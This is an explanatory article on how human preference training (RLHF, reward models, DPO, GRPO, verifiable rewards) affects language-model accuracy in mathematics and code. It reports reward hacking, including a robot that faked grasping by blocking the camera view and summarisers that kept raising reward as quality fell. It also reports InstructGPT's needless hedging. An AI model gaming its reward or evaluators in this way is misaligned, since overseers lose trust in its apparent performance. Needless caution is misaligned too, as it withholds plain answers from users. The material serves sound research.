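# Human preference feedback and the reliability of language models in mathematics, coding and specialised work

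## How models are trained on human preferences

A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. It writes by drawing one token after another from these probabilities. Developers first train it on an enormous body of text, mostly from the internet, after which it does little more than continue whatever text it receives. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is one of the methods then used to train it to answer questions. People compare the model's answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and further training makes the first model more likely to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Lambert's (2025) textbook on RLHF describes how the field grew from this core into what is now called post-training, which covers everything developers do to a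 model after the initial training on raw text.

Companies adopted RLHF to make chat assistants helpful, polite and safe. Many developers now also want to use feedback to make models more accurate in mathematics, programming, medicine, law and other fields where readers can miss an error in fluent text. Feedback can change how an answer reads, whether it is correct, or whether the model answers correctly every time, but improving one of these does not necessarily improve the others.

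### One question, two answers, one label

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two answers and a label recording which answer a person preferred. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, takes its running example from PRISM, a public collection of people's feedback on many language models. The prompt is "Do you know who the South African president is?" Flan-T5-XXL's answer was "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4's answer was that the president was Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, but that such positions change and it is worth checking a recent source. The person preferred GPT-4's answer.

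Ramaphosa had replaced Zuma in 2018, so the preferred answer was also the correct one. But the pair doesn't show that the rater chose it for being correct. GPT-4's answer is also longer and more courteous, and it includes a caution. A rater who didn't know who governs South Africa could have picked it for any of those reasons. The training algorithm gets thousands of these labels without the reasons behind them, and it learns whatever features the preferred answers share. If correct answers also tend to be long, length will predict the labels nearly as well as correctness does.

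Raters often mark how strongly they prefer one answer, on a scale of five or eight points, though developers usually reduce this to a plain win or loss before training. Developers ask for comparisons because people find it much easier to compare answers consistently than to score them consistently, as Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) found in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. But a comparison is only relative. Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of the textbook, that the chosen answer is often not correct in any absolute sense, and both answers may be wrong. In mathematics, a developer can avoid this problem by building pairs without a rater, marking a solution with the right final answer as preferred over one with a wrong answer.

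### The reward model

Nobody can afford to have a person judge every answer a model gives during training, so developers train the reward model to stand in for the rater. It gives each answer a number, and a formula from 1952, which bears the names of the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, connects those numbers to people's choices. The Bradley–Terry formula assumes that every answer has a hidden strength, and that the chance of A beating B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If we write each strength as exp(r), where r is the reward, this becomes

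P(rater prefers A to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

where σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. When the two rewards are equal the chance is 50%. A gap of 1 in A's favour gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Chess ratings work on the same principle, as Christiano and colleagues remark: the difference between two players' points gives an estimate of the chance that one beats the other.

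The reward model is usually a copy of the language model with a small new layer at the end that outputs a single number instead of next-token probabilities. Lambert's *Reward Modeling* derives the training rule from the formula. For each pair, the penalty is −log σ(reward of the chosen answer − reward of the rejected one). The penalty is 0.13 when the reward model scores the chosen answer 2 points higher, 0.69 when it scores the two equally, and 2.13 when it scores the rejected answer 2 points higher. Training lowers the total penalty over all pairs, so confident mistakes change the model most.

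The formula uses only differences in reward, so adding 10 to the reward of every answer to a given prompt changes none of its predictions. The pairs therefore contain no information on whether the better of two answers is good enough. This hardly matters for questions of tone, but it matters for questions with a right answer, because a rater who picks the less wrong of two wrong proofs leaves the same record as one who picks a right proof over a wrong one.

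The formula also implies that raters stop making mistakes once the gap is large enough, which is not how people behave. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, whatever the gap. A gap of 2 then gives a probability of 84% instead of 88%, and the probability never exceeds 95%. This assumption suits a rater whose attention occasionally slips, but not one who misses the same subtle error every time. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, raise a more basic doubt. They observe that the formula came from matching players in games, and that it is unclear why it should carry over to answers that are each compared with so few others. They also call the practice successful and derive a convergence rate for reward models of this kind, so their doubt concerns the justification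 more than the practice.

### From the reward to a new model

With a reward model in hand, the developer returns to the language model. It draws an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm (most often one called proximal policy optimisation, or PPO) adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Then the cycle starts again with another prompt. What the algorithm tries to maximise is

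average reward − β × divergence from the starting model

The divergence here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is the average, over the answers that the new model gives, of the logarithm of each answer's new probability divided by its old one. It is zero if nothing has changed, and it grows as the new model concentrates on answers that the old one rarely gave. The number β sets how heavily the new model is penalised for moving away from the old one.

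*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gives two reasons for penalising a model as it moves away from the original model. The penalty keeps the model from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the answers close to those the reward model was trained on. The reward model's scores may be meaningless for answers outside that range.

This objective has an exact solution, and a good deal of the later argument turns on its form. For each prompt, the best possible new model is

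new probability of an answer = old probability × exp(reward / β) ÷ Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. The proof is short. Write the reward as β × log exp(reward / β) and fold it into the divergence term. The objective then turns into a constant minus β times the divergence between the new model and the distribution on the right-hand side. A divergence cannot fall below zero, and it reaches zero only when the two distributions are the same. Lambert, in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, goes through the algebra line by line.

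Suppose the starting model answers the South African question with "Zuma" 60% of the time and "Ramaphosa" 40% of the time, the reward model scores Ramaphosa 2 points higher, and β is 1. The weight on Ramaphosa becomes 0.4 × exp(2), or 2.96, while the weight on Zuma stays at 0.6. Dividing each weight by their total gives a new model that answers Ramaphosa 83% of the time. This would be 97% with β at 0.5 and 52% with β at 4. Truth affects the calculation only through the raters' preferences, so if they had preferred the short, confident "Jacob Zuma" by the same margin, that answer would have risen from 60% to 92% with β at 1.

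Training of this kind reweights answers that the model could already give, so an answer with zero probability in the starting model stays at zero. An answer with a probability of one in a million needs a reward about 14β higher to become as likely as one that the model gives almost always. The solution describes an ideal end point for each prompt taken separately, so it does not establish that feedback cannot teach anything new, although some people read it that way. In a real network all prompts share the same parameters, so training on one problem alters the answers to others. Developers also repeat the process with the new model as the starting point, which compounds small shifts in probability.

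### DPO, a shortcut to the same solution

Reinforcement learning against a reward model is laborious. It keeps several large models running at once and has to draw fresh answers throughout. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to do without both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their method, DPO, takes the solution above and solves it for the reward:

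reward = β × log(new probability ÷ old probability) + β × log Z

Any trained model therefore implies a reward function, namely the one for which it would be the ideal result. Z is a nuisance, since computing it would mean summing over every answer the model could possibly write. But Z is the same for both answers to a prompt, and the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between rewards, so it cancels. What remains is a formula for the rater's choice that contains nothing but the probabilities that the two models assign:

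P(rater prefers A to B) = σ(β × log(new(A) / old(A)) − β × log(new(B) / old(B)))

The developer adjusts the new model until this formula fits the labels. The example above can be used to check the formula, with β set to 1. The probability of "Ramaphosa" rose from 40% to 83%, a factor of 2.08, while that of "Zuma" fell from 60% to 17%, a factor of 0.28. The first factor is 7.4 times the second. The natural logarithm of 7.4 is about 2, and the logistic function of 2 is 88%, which is the preference that corresponds to a reward gap of 2.

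DPO spread quickly because it needs little compute and is easy to run. Lambert lists Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 3 and Nemotron 4 among the models whose developers used it or a variant. The two methods have the same ideal solution, but in practice they can produce different results. Plain DPO learns from a fixed set of answer pairs, often from other models, so it gets no labels on the new mistakes that the model starts to make during training. It also rewards only the margin between the two answers. The probability of the chosen answer can therefore fall, as long as that of the rejected answer falls further, and the lost probability then goes to answers that nobody compared. This may be harmless when the preference is about style, but it is worrying when the chosen answer is the correct solution to a problem. How much it matters in practice is not well known.

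Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on sentiment control, summarisation and single-turn dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. It matched or outperformed PPO-based RLHF, but none of these tests measured correctness on problems with a known answer. Lambert thinks the choice of algorithm matters far less than the starting model and the data. If so, most of the debate should be about the labels. In open research, much of the labelling no longer involves people. Either a strong model picks the better answer, or the developers take the chosen answers from a large model and the rejected ones from a small one, as with the recent open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3.

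### From backflips to chat assistants

Researchers developed this method for goals that are easy to recognise but hard to write down. Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. A person watched two clips of the system's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. The system fitted a reward function to these choices, trained to maximise it, and produced new clips for the person to compare. On eight simulated robotics tasks, it performed nearly as well after 700 comparisons as a system given the true reward. In the best-known result, a one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. Nobody could have demonstrated the movement by hand, and a reward function that the researchers spent about two hours writing produced a clumsier flip.

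The Atari results were more mixed. In the game Qbert, the method eventually performed nearly as well as ordinary reinforcement learning when a program supplied labels that exactly matched the true score, but with human labels it never got past the first level. The researchers guessed that short clips of Qbert are confusing and hard to judge. A single run is weak evidence, but this is an early case in which the algorithm could do the task and the raters' labels were not good enough for it to learn from.

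OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the post that announced the work, describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hold its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. Researchers now call this reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure. The team fixed the problem without changing the algorithm, by adding lines to the scene that helped raters judge depth. More generally, the post says the method is "only as good as the human evaluator's intuition about what behaviors look correct".

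Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI applied the approach to text at scale three years later. They collected 64,832 comparisons of short summaries of Reddit posts, trained a reward model on them, and used it to train a summarisation model with reinforcement learning. Raters preferred this model's summaries to the original posters' own 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%. Some of the advantage came from length, since the models trained on feedback wrote longer summaries. Controlling for length lowered their scores by about five percentage points, but raters still preferred the summaries of the larger of the two feedback models about 65% of the time.

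The researchers also tested what the reward model had learned, and found that it responded to both meaning and surface features such as length. When they swapped the roles of the people in a summary, making it false but just as readable, the larger reward model rated the original higher 97% of the time. But when a person had improved a summary by shortening it, the reward model rated the improved version higher only 63% of the time, while human judges preferred it 76% of the time.

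Raters judged that light training against an earlier version of the reward model improved the summaries. Heavier training made them worse even as the predicted reward kept rising, and eventually the reward model's scores were inversely related to people's preferences. The divergence penalty is meant to prevent this, but it works only if β is chosen well.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) then applied the same method to general-purpose assistants. Its raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Lambert, in *Introduction*, describes preference training as now used alongside imitation of good answers and a newer stage in which the reward comes from an automatic check, such as whether the final answer matches the correct one (a verifiable reward).

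### When the question has a right answer

A person judging a summary has the original post and can read it in a minute. A person judging the warmth of a reply needs only their own reaction, which is very nearly what the developer wants to measure. But the correctness of a mathematical proof or an answer about a drug interaction does not depend on what the rater thinks, and the rater may not know whether it is correct. Stiennon and colleagues wrote that they were particularly interested in extending human feedback to tasks where people cannot easily evaluate the output.

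Suppose two answers differ only in that one is correct and the other is wrong, and raters pick the correct one 60% of the time. The Bradley–Terry formula turns 60% into a reward gap of log(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. With β at 0.1, the solution above multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(4.1), or about 58. A model that began at even odds ends up correct 98% of the time, far more often than the raters, because their random errors average out over many labels. But if the wrong answers read a little better, and raters pick the correct one only 40% of the time, the same arithmetic leaves the model correct less than 2% of the time. More labels from the same raters would not help, because they would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong reward gap.

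Real cases are more complicated. A reward model has to recognise correctness in answers that nobody has labelled, which is much harder than recognising length, and raters will choose the correct answer more than half the time for some kinds of question and less than half the time for others. Still, the toy case explains how sensible people can expect opposite results from the same method. Much depends on whether the raters tend to prefer correct answers or incorrect ones, and the choice of algorithm can't settle that.

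Accuracy, consistency and calibration are separate measures of whether a model is right. Accuracy is the share of single attempts that are correct. Consistency means being correct on every repeated attempt and on reworded versions of the same question, so a model that gives the same wrong answer each time is not consistent in this sense. If a model with 80% accuracy answers every question five times and always gets the same 80% of questions right, its consistency over the five attempts is 80%. If it instead has an independent 80% chance of being right on each attempt, it gets only about 33% of the questions right all five times. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. In a well-calibrated model, 90% of the answers given with 90% confidence are correct. A model that is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, even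 though 40% of its answers are wrong.

A preference pair provides only indirect information about a model's reliability. It compares one sampled response with another, but doesn't show what the model would answer if asked the same question again. The training objective averages reward over attempts, so it adds no bonus for getting a question right every time. Raters may also differ on whether to reward an honest "I am not sure" or mark it down.

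Researchers have drawn four different conclusions about what human feedback can do for correctness. Some think it changes the style of a model's answers more than its ability, and mostly brings out what the model learned in earlier training. Others think automatic checks should replace human preference wherever a computer can test the answer. A third group would keep human judges but have experts assess each step of the reasoning, so that a model gets no credit for reaching the right answer by luck. The most pessimistic view is that training on approval makes wrong answers more convincing, and so harder for raters to catch.

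## The view that feedback changes manner more than ability

On this view, a language model gets nearly all its knowledge and skill from pretraining, the initial training on raw text. Preference training then selects among what the model can already do. It affects the tone and layout of the model's answers, the requests it refuses, and whether it attempts an answer.

Ouyang and colleagues showed GPT-3, an OpenAI model without preference training, a short Python function and asked what one of its lists was for. GPT-3 produced four options labelled A to D, which is a reasonable way to continue a text that looks like an exam paper. InstructGPT, the version they had trained on human feedback, explained that the list stores binomial coefficients, which was nearly right. But GPT-3 did answer the question in about half of its attempts, and hardly any of the feedback concerned code, so the feedback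 seems mostly to have taught the model to respond to questions by answering them.

The small amount of feedback also supports the view. InstructGPT's reward model learned from rankings on about 33,000 prompts, with four to nine answers each. Even if raters had ranked nine answers every time and used ties freely, the rankings would contain less than 100 kilobytes of information in total, about as much as a few chapters of a book and far too little to teach calculus or contract law. Most of the ranked answers also came from the model itself, so they contained few facts new to it. Both points limit how many new facts the model could learn from the labels, but not how much the labels could improve its use of the facts it already has, and much of mathematics consists of using known facts well.

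### GPT-4 before and after

The best-known evidence comes from an appendix to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI tested GPT-4 on the multiple-choice questions from 28 exams, once after pretraining and again after RLHF. The average score was 73.7% before RLHF and 74.0% after. Each prompt began with solved questions from a similar exam, so even the pretrained model had examples of the kind of answer to give. OpenAI concluded that the model's exam performance came mainly from pretraining.

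Scores rose on 13 of the exams and fell on 15. On AP Calculus BC, an American school exam at first-year university level, the score fell from 66.7% to 57.8%, and on AP Microeconomics it fell from 90.0% to 76.7%. On AP Chemistry it rose from 58.3% to 71.7%. Much of this may be chance, since the fall in calculus amounts to only four of 45 multiple-choice questions. Chance affects the average across all the exams less. If the exams had about 50 questions each, the average's margin of error would be roughly three points, so the comparison could have missed a small gain or loss but not a large one.

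OpenAI did not compare the two versions on free-response questions, because its method of collecting those answers probably favoured a model that follows instructions. That was fair, but it left out written solutions, where better use of existing knowledge would be most likely to show. OpenAI also aimed the RLHF at what users wanted and at safety, and feedback from mathematicians on mathematics might have affected the calculus score differently.

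The model's behaviour changed far more than its exam scores. OpenAI reports that GPT-4 responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5 and followed company policy on sensitive requests, such as those for medical advice, 29% more often. On a standard set of test prompts, it produced toxic text 0.73% of the time, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5. These figures compare GPT-4 with an older model, not its own pretrained version, so they don't isolate the effect of feedback. OpenAI also had GPT-4 grade replies against written rules on when to refuse, so human preferences were only part of the reward. Still, one of the report's examples clearly shows a change of manner. An early version of GPT-4 refused to say where to find cheap cigarettes, though it presumably had the information, while the later one warned about smoking and then listed places to try.

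TruthfulQA is harder to fit into the view. This benchmark tests whether a model can tell facts from popular falsehoods, for example on whether you can teach an old dog new tricks. Pretrained GPT-4 did only slightly better on it than GPT-3.5, and RLHF then improved its score considerably, although OpenAI had not checked whether any of the test questions were in the RLHF data. So the model gave more correct answers after feedback. Someone who holds the view can reply that a pretrained model predicts what people write, that people often write proverbs, and that feedback taught the model to give the fact when it had absorbed both. This is plausible, but it stretches "manner" to cover which of two contradictory statements the model asserts, and for the person asking, that is the difference between a right answer and a wrong one. (The same training made GPT-4's stated confidence a worse guide to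 whether it was right.)

### What InstructGPT gained and lost

In 85% of comparisons, raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's. The figure was still 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of how to follow instructions. Raters even preferred the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a network), to a GPT-3 with 175 billion. The small model is very unlikely to have stored more knowledge than one over a hundred times its size, so this is good evidence that human preference can rise a long way without any gain in knowledge.

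InstructGPT also became more truthful by some measures. In tasks such as summarising, where the answer should use only information in the supplied text, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues report in their summary that it gave truthful and informative answers on TruthfulQA about twice as often as GPT-3, but they call the improvement small in their more detailed discussion. The 1.3-billion-parameter version did slightly worse on the test than a GPT-3 of the same size. When the prompt told the models to reply "I have no comment" unless they were certain, InstructGPT tended not to answer, while GPT-3 was more likely to state a falsehood confidently.

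InstructGPT could be too cautious. When asked what happens when you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it began by saying that nobody could predict the result accurately. The researchers suspected that this was because they had told raters to reward humility.

Feedback also lowered some scores on standard benchmarks. InstructGPT's first versions did worse than GPT-3 on SQuAD and DROP, which test reading comprehension, on HellaSwag, which tests common sense, and on translation from French to English. Researchers call such losses an alignment tax. To reduce them, the team alternated between feedback training and further training to predict pretraining text, with eight times as many pretraining examples as feedback episodes. This reduced the losses on every dataset without making raters like the answers less. HellaSwag scores ended up above GPT-3's, but DROP, SQuAD and translation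 scores stayed below. The team also tried raising the divergence penalty, β, but this greatly reduced the reward and never fully restored the DROP and SQuAD scores.

### Falls in grade-school mathematics

An appendix to *SimPO* (2024) reports a larger loss. In the paper, Meng and colleagues introduce a simpler relative of DPO and compare it with eight other preference-training methods. They measured the loss on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with numerical answers. One of their starting models was Llama-3-Instruct, which its developers had already trained on preferences. The new preference pairs were general, and a reward model, not people, had ranked the answers.

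| Llama-3-Instruct (8 billion parameters) | Before | After DPO | After SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, adjusted for length | 26.0% | 40.3% | 44.7% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects) | 67.1% | 66.9% | 65.6% |
| TruthfulQA | 51.7% | 59.0% | 60.7% |
| GSM8K | 68.7% | 49.8% | 50.7% |

The first row shows a large gain in win rate, as judged by a language model. Scores on MMLU, which mostly tests knowledge, barely changed, which is broadly consistent with the view. But the model's score on arithmetic reasoning fell by more than a quarter, which is hard to describe as a change of manner. Anyone comparing the two versions by win rate alone would have chosen the one that was worse at mathematics.

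The results for the other methods suggest a partial explanation. Four of the nine methods (RRHF, SLiC-HF, CPO and ORPO) include a term that directly raises the probability of the preferred answer. Under DPO and SimPO, that probability can fall. On Llama-3-Instruct, these four methods lost 1 to 4 points on GSM8K, while the other five lost 10 to 25. When training started from Llama-3-Base, the four ended within 4 points of the starting score, while the others lost 7 to 24.

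The two Mistral models fit this less well. For the version that its developer had not instruction-tuned, RRHF lowered the score from 28.1% to 4.8% despite having the extra term, while KTO raised it to 38.5% without the term. All nine methods left the other version within about five points of its starting score. Meng and colleagues suggest that the extra term protected ORPO, and they cite other researchers who prevented losses in mathematics by adding one. If they are right, much of the damage came from the training method and was avoidable, as some of it was for InstructGPT.

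Some of the lost points may also reflect a change in format. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) warn in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that feedback narrows the range of answers a model gives, so a test that requires a rigid format may score it unfairly. A model that solves the problem but states the result in a chattier way could lose the point. But the GSM8K prompts included five worked examples of the expected format, so this is a less likely explanation for a fall of 19 points. Reading the failed solutions would show how many were actually wrong.

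### Reward scores for right and wrong solutions

General preference training can only improve mathematics if the reward favours correct solutions. To build a test set for *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) had a language model answer GSM8K questions several times, compared each final number with the known answer, and scored all the solutions with a reward model. The scores of correct and incorrect solutions overlapped substantially, and it was not rare for a correct solution to score lower than an incorrect one to the same question. They then kept only the pairs in which the correct solution scored higher, so the gap of about ten points that they report between the chosen and rejected solutions was measured only on those pairs.

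Such a reward can still be useful. Suppose a model gets a question right half the time, and its scores follow a bell curve with an average of 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, and a standard deviation of 3 for both. A wrong answer then outscores a right one 41% of the time. But with β at 1, the ideal solution of the RLHF objective multiplies the odds of a right answer by exp(1), which raises accuracy from 50% to 73%.

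If the wrong answers' scores vary a little more, with a standard deviation of 3.5, the same formula multiplies the odds of a right answer by exp(−0.625) and accuracy falls to 35%, even though right answers still have the higher average score. Accuracy falls because training gives the most weight to the highest-scoring answers, and a more varied set of wrong answers includes more with extremely high scores. Whether training helps therefore depends heavily on which answers score highest, which can't be determined from average scores alone.

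This gives the view a plausible mechanism. If a reward model responds strongly to tone, length and layout but only weakly and unevenly to correctness, training on its scores will change style a great deal and raise or lower accuracy slightly. GPT-4's exam results seem to fit this pattern. A reward that tracked correctness closely might improve accuracy much more.

### Larger models and code

The losses described so far are not inevitable. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic (2021) found that modest interventions to make models helpful, honest and harmless did not reduce the performance of large models. Four months later, Bai and colleagues tested full RLHF on models of up to 52 billion parameters. Crowdworkers talked with a model and chose the more helpful of two replies, or the more harmful one when they were trying to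 provoke bad behaviour. The researchers then gave the trained models standard tests of knowledge, common sense and language. Small models did considerably worse than before the training. The two largest, with 13 and 52 billion parameters, did better when the prompt contained only the question and about as well as before when it also contained solved examples.

The second result for the large models supports the view, because examples helped the pretrained model roughly as much as feedback had helped the other version. If feedback had added knowledge, its advantage should have remained when both versions saw examples. The large models also improved on every test except TriviaQA, the test closest to pure recall of facts. The researchers note that the feedback came from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models, so it may have suited the large models better than the small ones. Whatever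 the reason, losses in small models may not carry over to large ones, and the Llama and Mistral models that lost points on GSM8K had only 7 or 8 billion parameters.

More surprisingly, the same conversational RLHF also hurt small models and helped large ones at coding. Bai and colleagues gave it to models with extra training on Python, then tested them on HumanEval, in which a model completes Python functions and a computer runs the results. The feedback data contained almost no code. The crowdworkers had no instructions to test programming, and most of them probably couldn't have judged it.

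For the 52-billion-parameter model they also measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, for k from 1 to 100. They chose the best sampling settings for each version, and the version trained on human feedback did better at every k. So conversational feedback from people who were not judging code made a model better at writing code that runs correctly.

The gains were modest, and the pretrained code model did slightly better than the feedback-trained version when the researchers put a couple of code examples in its prompt. When they put faulty code in the prompt, which usually makes a model write worse code, the feedback-trained version had no advantage. Bai and colleagues think the improvement came from following instructions better in general. If so, the model already had the skill, and either feedback or a good prompt could bring it out.

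### Drawing out an ability or adding one

Drawing out an ability that a model already has is a real improvement for its users. Most people ask a question once, in plain language and without solved examples, and cannot know that a better prompt would have produced the right answer. If feedback raises the share of these questions that the model answers correctly, the model has become more accurate in the ordinary sense. The distinction between drawing out an ability and adding one matters a great deal to a developer who hopes that feedback will let a model solve problems it could never solve before. If feedback only selects among answers the model can already produce, there will eventually be no better answers left to select.

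The distinction between selecting solutions a model can already produce and giving it a new ability is one of degree, since a language model gives almost every possible answer at least a tiny probability. Suppose that a model solves a problem in 5% of its attempts, and that training raises this to 60%. Before training, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts was already 99.4%, so training has made an available solution more common. If the model had instead solved the problem once in a million attempts before training, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would have been about 0.01%. Raising that rate to 60% still counts as selection under the formula, but in practice the model has gained an ability.

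A measurement that separates the two would therefore need to compare the model before and after feedback in several conditions:

- with a plain question, and with the best prompt and examples that researchers can find for each version;
- on a single attempt, and on hundreds of attempts at the same problem;
- on new problems with answers that a computer can check and that a model can't easily guess.

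If feedback only draws out ability the model already has, the gain should be largest for a single attempt at a plain question and should shrink or disappear with good prompts and many attempts. With enough attempts, the trained model may even do worse than the earlier version, because it concentrates on its most likely answer and stops producing rarer correct ones. If feedback adds ability, the trained model should solve problems that the earlier version fails with any prompt, even after hundreds of attempts. Multiple-choice exams are useless for comparing the models over many attempts, since random guessing among four options will almost certainly produce the right answer within 100 tries. GPT-4's exam results therefore can't show whether feedback adds ability or only draws it out.

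Of these experiments, the code test by Bai and colleagues comes closest to such a test, but its results are mixed. If feedback only improved selection, its advantage should shrink as the number of attempts, k, grows, yet the feedback model kept its lead even at 100 attempts. However, the pretrained model matched it when given a good prompt, which suggests that without one it wasted many attempts on text that was not a serious answer. Researchers can apply the same test to any other reward, including one based on automatically checked answers, which would at least remove the doubt about whether the reward separates right answers from wrong ones.

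## The view that automatic checks should replace human preference

A computer can mark some answers without a rater or a reward model. If the correct answer to a word problem is 42, a short program can find the final number in a solution and compare it with 42. Other programs can run tests on a function the model has written, or check whether a reply has the three paragraphs the prompt asked for. People who hold this view think developers should train on such checks wherever they exist and keep preference labels for everything else.

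Part of the argument for automatic checks is cost. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese developer DeepSeek describes training R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, with 16 answers to each of 32 questions at every step. No developer would pay people to mark all of the roughly 5.3 million answers. A reward model could also score them at low cost, but length and politeness can affect its scores. A program that compares only final answers applies the same standard to every answer, and a confident tone has no effect on the result. Science News, in *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models doesn't provide all the answers*, similarly contrasts human preference, a subjective target, with problems in mathematics and code, which have answers that a program can verify.

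*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) gave the method its usual name, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It kept the RLHF objective, including the divergence penalty, but replaced the reward model's score with 10 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Under that objective, the ideal model's odds of answering correctly are the starting model's odds multiplied by exp(10 / β). With the β of 0.05 used for the 8-billion-parameter model, the factor is exp(200), a number with 87 digits. The ideal model would be right practically every time on any training question that the starting model could answer at all. Real training stops far short of this, but if the answer key is right, correct answers always earn a higher reward than wrong ones. That is not guaranteed with a reward model whose scores for right and wrong solutions overlap, as they did in the test by Pukdee and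 colleagues.

### One training step, worked through

The best-known algorithm for this kind of training is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and a program gives each one a reward of 1 or 0. To calculate each answer's advantage, the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from the answer's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It then makes the tokens in answers with a positive advantage more probable and the tokens in answers with a negative advantage less probable.

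Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are correct. The average reward is 2/8, or 0.25, and the standard deviation is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, or 0.43. Each correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.43, or +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.43, or −0.58. The advantages of the two correct answers add up to +3.46, which balances the −3.46 total for the six wrong ones. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so a bad step in a correct solution also becomes more probable.

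If a share p of the answers in a group is correct, the advantage is √((1 − p) / p) for a correct answer and −√(p / (1 − p)) for a wrong one. A single success among eight attempts gets +2.65, while each success gets only +0.38 when seven of the eight are correct. The algorithm gives most weight to rare successes on hard questions and rare failures on easy ones. A group has no effect if its answers are all right or all wrong, because every reward then equals the average. This limits what the model can learn from very hard questions. If it solves a problem in 1% of its attempts, only about 15% of groups of 16 will contain a correct answer.

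PPO, the older algorithm, trains another network of about the same size as the language model to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves a lot of memory and computing. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, tested which parts of GRPO matter. Their simplest alternative discarded the wrong answers and trained the model to imitate the correct ones. It raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, from 23.6% to 52.3% on three mathematics tests, compared with 56.3% for GRPO. Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, made little difference. GRPO's main advantage over a plainer algorithm was that it ignores groups with no correct answer. The plainer algorithm did worse because it trained the model to make every answer in those groups less likely.

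*Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a later variant of this scheme that drops the division by the standard deviation, and another that leaves out questions with no correct sample. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) keeps a group only if it has at least one correct and one incorrect answer. In May 2026, *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) still applied the basic scheme, with a rule-based checker, to models that use tools to solve mathematics problems.

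### Preference pairs without a judge

A developer can also keep preference training but use automatic checks to choose the preferred answers. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) had Llama-2-70B-Chat write 30 solutions to each GSM8K training problem and compared each final answer with the answer key. They paired correct solutions with incorrect ones, up to ten pairs per problem, and trained the model on the pairs with a form of DPO. The new model then wrote the solutions for the next round. No person judged any pair, but the researchers added the dataset's human-written solution to the correct ones in case the model had produced none.

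Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 55.6% to 73.1% after one round and to 78.0%, 81.1% and 81.6% after the next three. On MATH, which has harder competition problems, it rose from 12.5% to 20.8%. Doubling the number of pairs in the first round gave only 74.8% on GSM8K, so fresh solutions from the improved model helped more than extra pairs from the old one. Plain DPO on the first round's pairs reached 61.8%, slightly below the 63.5% from imitating the human-written solutions. The full method differs from plain DPO by an extra term that directly raises the probability of the correct solution. Without this term, that probability fell during training. A similar term in the *SimPO* comparison seemed only to limit the losses on GSM8K, whereas here the model gained 26 points, so what the pairs reward clearly matters as well.

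It is less clear that the model learns from the correctness of the answer. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) took one model's solutions to 3,500 problems and built four sets of preference pairs: correct over incorrect, correct over correct, incorrect over incorrect, and incorrect over correct. They used each set to train Nemotron-8B, which averaged about 71.1% on a range of mathematics tests before this training. Its average rose with all four sets, to between 71.9% and 73.0%. Correct over incorrect helped most, but even preferring incorrect solutions to correct ones helped a little.

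Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the signal comes from the quality of the reasoning. They had a language model rate solutions on five qualities, then trained Nemotron-8B on the pairs that differed most in each. Step coherence, or whether each step follows from the one before, was the most consistently useful quality. Training on about 5,000 pairs chosen for it worked about as well as training on the full 16,500. But all the gains were small, and the four sets differed by only 1.1 points, so chance may explain part of the ranking. Nemotron-8B was also already good at mathematics. The correctness of the answer may matter much more for a weaker model such as Llama-2, which got nearly half of the GSM8K problems wrong.

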